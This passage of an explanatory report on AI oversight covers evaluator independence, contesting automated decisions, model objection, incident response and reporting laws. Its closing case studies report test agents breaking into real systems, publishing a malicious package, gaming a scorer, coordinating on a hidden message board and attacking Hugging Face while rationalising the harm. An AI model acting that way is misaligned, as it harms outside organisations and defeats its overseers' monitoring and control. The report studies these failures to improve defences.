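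Evaluators also have no power to delay a model. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This published disagreement had no automatic effect, because under Anthropic's policy a model counts as "highly capable", which can make outside review compulsory, only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the main threshold.

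The timetable in that policy has the same weakness. Outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days but sets no deadline for its own reply. It hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board's review.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months in the programme looking for attempts by models to subvert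 human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work in public as an essential condition, which OpenAI accepted.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a doubt like the GPT-4o testers' can't raise it there in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI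 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

An evaluator's main protections are its contract and its reputation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem by requiring that its reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that the trust approve their selection. It also says that reviewers' organisations should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. But Gyges is right that the authority is revocable, because an AI company, unlike a bank with government examiners, can end an evaluator's access by declining to renew it.

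### People affected by a decision

People who are refused a loan or a job by an AI system have rights that the company must respect by law. In the European Union, these come from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data.

| Right | Who must answer | By when | What pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85: complain about a breach of the act | The market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account | No date in the article | Nothing |
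| AI Act, Article 86: obtain an explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The deployer | No date in the article | Nothing |
| GDPR, Article 21: object to the use of one's personal data | The organisation that controls the data | One month, or three in complex cases | The use of that person's data, if they ask for this |
| GDPR, Article 22: contest a fully automated decision and have a person intervene | The organisation that controls the data | One month, or three in complex cases | Nothing; the decision stands until someone changes it |

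An objection under Article 21 of the GDPR is unusual because it can limit the disputed use of data before the objection is resolved. While the organisation checks whether it has compelling grounds to continue, the objector can use Article 18 to make it restrict its use of the data. However, the right to object applies only when the organisation relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests to justify using the data, so it often won't cover a bank that needs the data to decide on a loan contract.

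Article 22 has a different gap, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal, even if the employee rarely overrides the computer. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In Colorado, a right to human review of automated decisions takes effect in January 2027.

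The GDPR usually lets people make these requests for free, and they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court if the answer is unsatisfactory. This protects them from being ignored but does little for others the same system has treated the same way.

Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 loan applicants a year because it misreads a common type of payslip. If 50 of them contest the decision and reviewers correct every case, 950 people still have no loan, and the model will keep misreading that type of payslip. Each reviewer has the authority to change only one decision and usually sees only one file, so the error can look like an isolated mistake. Many applicants will not contest the refusal, perhaps because they assume it was correct.

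To correct the model itself, someone has to count the reversals. The bank could record the reason for each one and require reviewers to escalate once they have reversed, for example, five refusals for the same reason. Whoever receives the escalation would need the authority to suspend the model for anyone with that type of payslip. An Article 85 complaint can also draw attention to the whole system because it goes to an authority that supervises the product, but the complainant can't force the authority to act by a set date.

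### Models that object

AI models can also disagree with an instruction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the behaviour the company tries to instil in training. It allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector: Claude can argue against an instruction, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation, or decline a task it judges sufficiently unethical. Claude should not deceive people, sabotage the work, secretly hold back effort, or resist shutdown or retraining. If Anthropic tells Claude to stop, Claude should comply and may state its disagreement.

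Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, because abandoning a task halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting it. It compares this to a surgeon with doubts, who should decline an operation rather than walk out in the middle.

Anthropic limits its models' dissent because nobody can yet verify whether a model's values and judgment deserve trust. If training has left a flaw in a model, its arguments against a shutdown may come from that flaw. Anthropic accepts for now that, under these limits, people will sometimes overrule a model that was right.

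Under these rules, a model can stop working on a task but cannot delay its own shutdown. Declining a task is therefore a stronger objection than a staff memo, because the work doesn't get done unless the user finds another way. It can also affect far more people than an employee's refusal of a single assignment, because a model trained to refuse a certain kind of request will tend to refuse it in every conversation, which for its users amounts to partly stopping the system.

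A model that objects has little assurance of a reply. Anthropic has committed to developing ways for Claude to flag disagreement, but no one has to answer an objection by a fixed date. A model also has nothing like protection from retaliation, since the developer can respond to an objection by retraining the model until it no longer objects.

### Should an objection pause deployment?

The GPT-4o update is the best argument for pausing a release while an objection to it is reviewed. The testers noticed something that every formal measure had missed. A pause also would not have inconvenienced users much, because they would have kept the previous version, which OpenAI restored a few days later.

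But a pause is useful only if someone spends it looking for the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the testers had not named it. A week's delay might have ended with the same good numbers and the same launch. The escalation rule from the previous section can include this. Let *r* be the share of objections that turn out to be right, *c* the chance that an investigation during the pause finds the fault, *L* the loss from going ahead with a fault, and *D* the total cost of the pause and the investigation. A pause is worth its cost when

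*r* × *c* × *L* > *D*

If one objection in ten is right, the investigation finds half of the real faults, and a faulty launch costs $2 million, then a pause to investigate is worth up to $100,000. Asking the objector what a bad response would look like, and then testing for it, makes the investigation more likely to find a real fault.

The GPT-4o case gives no estimate of *r*. It became famous because the testers were right, and OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease carries little information. A company could measure this by recording each doubt before launch and checking it against what happened afterwards.

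Automatic pauses cause delays, and people can also use them strategically. An employee could object to hold up a rival team's product, and a competitor could file thousands of complaints. A developer ordered to stop a system can object too. When Anthropic objected to the US government's order to suspend access to its models in June 2026, an automatic pause on the order would have kept the models available while the two sides argued. Any rule that lets objections pause actions therefore needs an exception for objections to stopping a system.

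A company could let a small group of designated testers pause a launch without giving them a veto. The testers could trigger a hold of, for example, three working days, and a named manager outside the product team would have to investigate and answer in writing. The manager could then approve the launch even if the testers still disagreed, but would be on record as having heard their warning.

The case for a pause is weaker once a system is in use, because people may depend on it. If a hospital switched off its scan-reading tool over one patient's complaint, other patients would wait longer for their results. With a narrower hold, like the one the GDPR allows, a doctor would read that patient's scan without the tool while the hospital checks the complaint. Several independent complaints about the same kind of error on one type of scan would justify suspending the tool for all scans of that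 type.

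## Incident response: handling harm that has begun and reporting it

Incident response begins when there are signs that harm has started or is close, whereas an objection often concerns harm that someone expects. People usually have to limit the harm before they understand its cause.

The incident response method comes from computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current version. The 2012 edition treated incidents as fairly rare events that a specialist team could usually resolve within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition advises organisations to share lessons as they learn them.

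The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, adapts this cycle to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework also widens the definition of an incident to include harmful outputs, bias and declining accuracy. NIST's definition covers threats to information and computer systems and breaches of law or security policy, so it would hardly fit a model that flatters its users, as GPT-4o did. However, CoSAI's detailed procedures still deal mostly with attacks.

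### The cycle, step by step

Suppose an employer's expense agent has been claiming every taxi fare twice.

To prepare for incidents, the employer lists its AI systems, names an owner for each, keeps backups, and decides in advance who may do what in an emergency. Nelson and colleagues want the written policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. In CoSAI's sample allocation of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. CoSAI also recommends rehearsing with a quarterly discussion exercise. For the expense agent, preparation would include a way for staff to file claims by hand while the agent is off.

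Detection means finding the few events that matter among many. CoSAI recommends logging each prompt and output, the model version, the documents the system retrieved and the tools it called. It also recommends collecting user complaints. A duplicate taxi claim would probably look normal in such a log, because each claim is a valid request to the expense software. The finance department is more likely to notice it in the monthly totals. Someone then has to declare an incident, which starts the response.

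In triage, responders check that the problem is real and estimate how bad and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the system is, what data is involved and whether the damage is recoverable, and advise against handling them in order of arrival. They use "escalation" for adding resources or time and "elevation" for bringing in more senior managers, so a plan that uses these terms should define them.

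Estimating the size of an incident is one of the hardest parts of responding to it. If the finance department checks only the sales team's claims, it may fix the problem there while the agent keeps overclaiming for everyone else.

Containment stops the harm from spreading. For example, the employer could remove the agent's permission to submit taxi claims. Repair removes the cause. Recovery returns the system to normal use and, in this case, gets the overpaid money back. The review covers why the agent claimed twice and why nobody noticed sooner.

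### Containing a fault in a model

If an ordinary program pays a claim twice, an engineer can often find the faulty line of code and correct it. The same is true if the fault lies in the agent's harness, perhaps because it resubmits a claim whenever the expense software is slow to reply. But if the fault lies in the model, there is no single line to correct, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Retraining takes time and may change other behaviour too, so responders have to restrict what the model can do, possibly for a long time.

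O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of these restrictions in *Deployment corrections*, written for developers of the most capable models. The paper sorts the restrictions into five groups, which a developer can combine.

| What the developer restricts | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block known abusers, or keep access only for an approved list | Attackers can open new accounts or take over approved ones |
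| Frequency of use | Cap the number of prompts or tool calls per hour | Slows the harm without ending it |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, limit autonomy, withdraw customers' ability to train the model further | Filters miss disguised requests |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
| The whole model | Withdraw it from the market, cut the power, or destroy it | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |

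In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and attackers use the extra capacity to run agents that steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and other safety-critical customers. It can do this quickly only because it drew up the list of exceptions beforehand. In another scenario, the attackers could break into the approved accounts, so the company withdraws the model completely instead of making exceptions.

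CoSAI adds measures for particular kinds of system. If a system keeps a memory of past conversations, responders can reset that memory. If a system looks up documents before answering, they can quarantine the source of any bad documents. If the system is an agent, they can disable its tools.

The deployer and the developer each control only some of these measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes deployers responsible for disabling affected applications and connections, while developers can revoke access, isolate the servers that run the model, or roll back to a version they know is safe. An employer can therefore cut its agent off from the expense software in minutes, but it must ask the developer to change the model itself.

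OpenAI used two of these measures on the sycophantic GPT-4o, first changing the system prompt and then rolling back the model. A rollback is only useful if the older version still exists and doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw several versions if it can't tell which ones are safe.

Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. Withdrawal becomes harder as more people come to rely on a model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the right to restrict a model into customer contracts and plan fallbacks for customers who lose access. Their approach assumes that the developer controls access, because a developer can't enforce most of these restrictions once anyone can download the model and run it on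 their own computers.

### Evidence

Containment can destroy the evidence that responders need to fix the fault. If the expense agent had saved a mistaken instruction to resubmit every taxi claim, resetting its memory would stop the overclaiming but also delete the instruction that caused it.

CoSAI therefore recommends making copies before containment. Responders should keep:

- the system prompt, the users' prompts and the model's settings
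- the model's raw outputs
- logs from the tools and outside services that the system used
- the contents of its memory and document database
- a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced

Saving raw outputs matters more for an AI model than for ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. An investigator who has only the prompt may never be able to reproduce what happened. Investigators should also check whether harmful inputs have entered the data for training future models.

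A deployer usually can't copy the model's weights, because it reaches the model through the developer's service. If the developer retires the version involved in an incident, the deployer can no longer test it. A contract could require the developer to keep that version until the investigation is over.

Harm may continue while responders make copies. Security teams sometimes let an intruder carry on so they can learn more, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the delay to break into other systems. For an agent, the best compromise is often to cut off its tools first, which stops most outside effects and leaves its memory and files intact. Responders can then copy everything before resetting the agent.

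Many teams will want to use AI to read the logs, which can run to millions of lines. CoSAI warns that attackers can target these tools too and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

### Repair, recovery and review

The repair depends on where the fault is. Responders might remove corrupted data, rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or retrain the model. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original failure after the repair.

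One clean test proves little if the fault appears only occasionally. If the agent duplicated one claim in 1,000, a test of 100 claims would miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). The responders would need about 3,000 test claims that resemble the real ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Recovery should be gradual. Both frameworks recommend verifying the system before it returns to use and monitoring it more closely afterwards, and CoSAI also recommends that senior managers approve the main stages. Nelson and colleagues add that an organisation should use set criteria to declare when recovery has ended, and write an after-action report. CoSAI recommends holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and focusing on weaknesses in the system rather than on blame. Each improvement needs an owner and a deadline.

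There is little evidence about which responses work best. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) examined one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three AI incident databases, and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. These made up 37% to 42% of the responses, depending on the database. Denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need. The study covers only what the press reported, and a company may announce a restriction but never carry it out.

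### Anthropic's late discoveries

In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during four sets of cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had left the connection open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
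- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
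- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. The company generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and it later acknowledged that its security work had neglected tests run by outside partners. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. This contained part of the harm well before anyone at Anthropic knew of it, and probably months before the company began to investigate.

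On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this disclosure prompted the company to search for incidents of its own. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

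The response took a week from the start of the review to publication, but detection had taken up to three months. Faster containment would have made little difference, because the test runs had ended long before. With live monitoring, a person could have stopped them, because each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to react to an alarm.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

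In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after investigators had rerun the models from points in the saved transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. These experiments required the full transcripts and working copies of the models, which is a good argument for CoSAI's list of evidence.

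The July account was still worth publishing because it let the affected organisations start repairs, and a company that waits for a settled explanation may wait for months. But early accounts should treat the cause as provisional, especially if it rests on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, would have made a similar mistake. In a later test, it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

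The repairs described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) include a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, state which targets are allowed, and monitor the runs live. They should also check that the task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Testing resumed once these measures were in place.

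The models themselves are harder to repair. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger in real use. The fault still seems to have become less common but not to have disappeared.

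### Reporting to the authorities

Anthropic chose to publish its incidents. Several laws and one voluntary code now set out when a company has to report to the authorities.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | At most 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
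| EU code of practice, for general-purpose models with systemic risk (voluntary) | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
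| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |

Under the EU's recently changed timetable, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The same reform made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office will receive some of the serious-incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*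 (2026).

These deadlines all start when a company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. A developer that takes seven months to discover a break-in can therefore still report it on time. The rules give companies a much stronger incentive to report known incidents quickly than to look for undiscovered ones.

Anthropic's four incidents probably fell below California's threshold. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The incidents might fall under the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Other laws can also apply. All 50 US states require companies to report certain data breaches, and the EU has separate rules for personal data, banks and critical infrastructure.

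Reporting an incident doesn't halt the system. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Article 73 gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures. Perez notes that US state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. Article 73 does protect evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause.

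### A test of reporting thresholds

A deadline is useless if the incident never meets the definition. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and nuclear safety to design a framework for deciding which incidents need international attention. It applies eight criteria in order:

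1. Causation: did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident goes up at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Pattern: does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
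5. Harm: does it fall into a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing it require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means it needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" means it needs no international response. Gomez and colleagues worked through ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point, and then varied the facts to see when the outcome changed.

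| Incident | Type of risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Cyberattack | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Multiple agents | Alert |
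| Chatbot users at several companies showed signs of psychological harm | Psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Loss of control | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Weapons | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Military use | Discard |
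| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Public safety | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated articles | Manipulation | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Manipulation | Escalate |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well on harm that builds up from many small cases. Nobody could show that any single conversation with a chatbot caused a user's breakdown, so the psychological harm counted only after the assessors grouped the cases.

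Even then, the result is less certain than the table suggests. According to the paper, both the Grok images and the psychological harm passed the severity test because of grouping. But the paper also reports that neither incident reached level 4 in any category by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores together, so an assessor who followed the scale strictly might have escalated neither incident.

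The school shooting shows a different gap. The framework excluded it because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not its cause. But the allegation is that a company's systems flagged a threat and nobody passed the warning on, which would be a failure of incident response.

This is a small test, and the framework's designers chose the incidents and judged the results. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might decide the close cases differently. The test includes few minor incidents, so it can't show how often the framework would raise false alarms. Gomez and colleagues also based their criticism of existing laws mainly on reading the texts, and didn't report how each law would have classified all ten incidents. Independent teams could provide stronger evidence by applying the framework and the laws to the same incidents and comparing the results. The paper recommends exercises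 with a wider range of participants.

### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents. They support their case for each with both the ten incidents and how other fields have handled the same problem.

Most AI reporting rules apply only after harm is confirmed. California's law, for example, requires developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to harm such as an injury. But a developer can discover the theft without ever learning what the thief did with the weights. Gomez and colleagues think reporting should come before harm when there is little time to act, the likely damage is severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization takes this approach with smallpox, where one case is enough to require a report. Gomez and colleagues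 found only one existing AI rule that requires reporting without confirmed harm, California's rule on models that deceive their developers. The EU code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches may be another, though the code is voluntary.

Rules also tend to assess each incident separately. At the peak, Grok's users were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but all of them together would score 4 or 5. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

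Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test, and others are too high. The AI Act requires a report when a system infringes fundamental-rights law, but no one has translated that into signs a developer could look for in its data. California's threshold for a catastrophe, which the state's whistleblower rules also use, is precise but very high. A breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall far below it. The EU's financial rules lie between these extremes. Their thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and more than €100,000 in losses.

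Finally, the rules are designed for incidents with a beginning and an end. Some harms continue at a low level across a large population, which Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This kind of harm has no single event to report, and if its presence alone required a report, the company would have to report continuously and the reports would soon mean little.

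Regulators need agreed definitions of each harm before better triggers can help solve these problems, and someone has to hold the data that would show the harm. Developers hold most of the early evidence but have the least incentive to report it, while hospitals, police and others who see the harm often can't tell that an AI system was involved. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

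### Escalating when harm leaves a set range

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for standing conditions. A company measures the usual rate of a harm, sets a limit around it, and escalates when the rate goes outside that limit. Banks monitor fraud in a similar way. They expect some losses every month and investigate when losses exceed the level they have decided to tolerate.

The proposal has three steps. First, developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and other companies' measures cover slightly different things. Second, developers measure each category continuously; today they publish occasional studies. Third, someone sets the limits that trigger a report, which might be a sudden spike, a sustained rise over a fixed period, or a rate above an absolute ceiling.

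Suppose the rate of risk factors among ChatGPT users rose from 0.07% to 0.10% after an update. With the same number of users, that would be over 200,000 more people a week. No individual conversation would qualify as a serious incident, but a limit of 0.08% would require the company to report the change and look for the cause. It could then roll the update back. The rise wouldn't prove that the update caused it, since a change in who uses the product or how the company detects distress could produce the same figure.

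The choice of baseline matters as much as the limit. If the company compares each quarter only with the one before and tolerates increases of up to 10%, a harm that grows by 5% a quarter will never trigger a report, even though it grows by about 22% a year. Comparing against a fixed baseline would reveal this increase. But if the baseline is taken from current use, the present level of harm counts as normal, including the 500,000 people already at risk, so regulators would also need an absolute ceiling that doesn't depend on what developers have measured so far.

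## How the four instruments worked in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving three times before those agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, testing or training continued or soon resumed.

Two reports, both published on August 26, describe what happened. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to late July. The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the training of its models and the company's response, so almost everything known about what its staff did comes from OpenAI.

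### From the first messages to the outage

The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. They installed software from an internal package server. Many agents shared one set of credentials for this server, and it could reach the internet.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make the server fetch things from the internet. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

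On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

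The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and this time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then brought a rebuilt server online with the known flaw blocked. Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

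### The break-in and its discovery

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again by another route. Later that day they had a new message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they didn't simply submit them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

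The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to deceive this imagined check. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

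Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't yet know whose agents they were. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role by accident. An alert on July 19 led it to investigate agents that were now breaking further into its own network. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

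### Escalation: no warning from the agents, and three from elsewhere

None of the agents METR studied warned a person. METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to report anything, though none looked for one. An agent that noticed a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board, where only other agents would read it.

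METR searched the transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and cautions that the model may have made mistakes or even misled the investigators. But OpenAI would probably have known if an agent had warned a member of staff, and it mentions no such warning.

OpenAI got warnings from its staff, its security tool and the outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone.

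The June 27 alert is a different kind of failure, because the escalation worked as designed. A monitor raised the alarm, and people on call investigated. They knew that agents were communicating through the package server and using it to move around the network, but they let the test continue. They apparently hadn't discovered that the agents already had administrator access. OpenAI hasn't explained why they let it continue.

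This alert also makes the leaders' ignorance on July 5 harder to explain, since responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. OpenAI describes the alert in the body of its technical report but omits it from the report's table of key events and from the shorter public account. The technical report acknowledges only that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account acknowledges that they "should have".

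### Objection: doubts that nobody read

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical or outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. In one METR transcript, an agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

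A few agents did hold back. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. OpenAI also found agents that left the message board after recognising what the others were doing.

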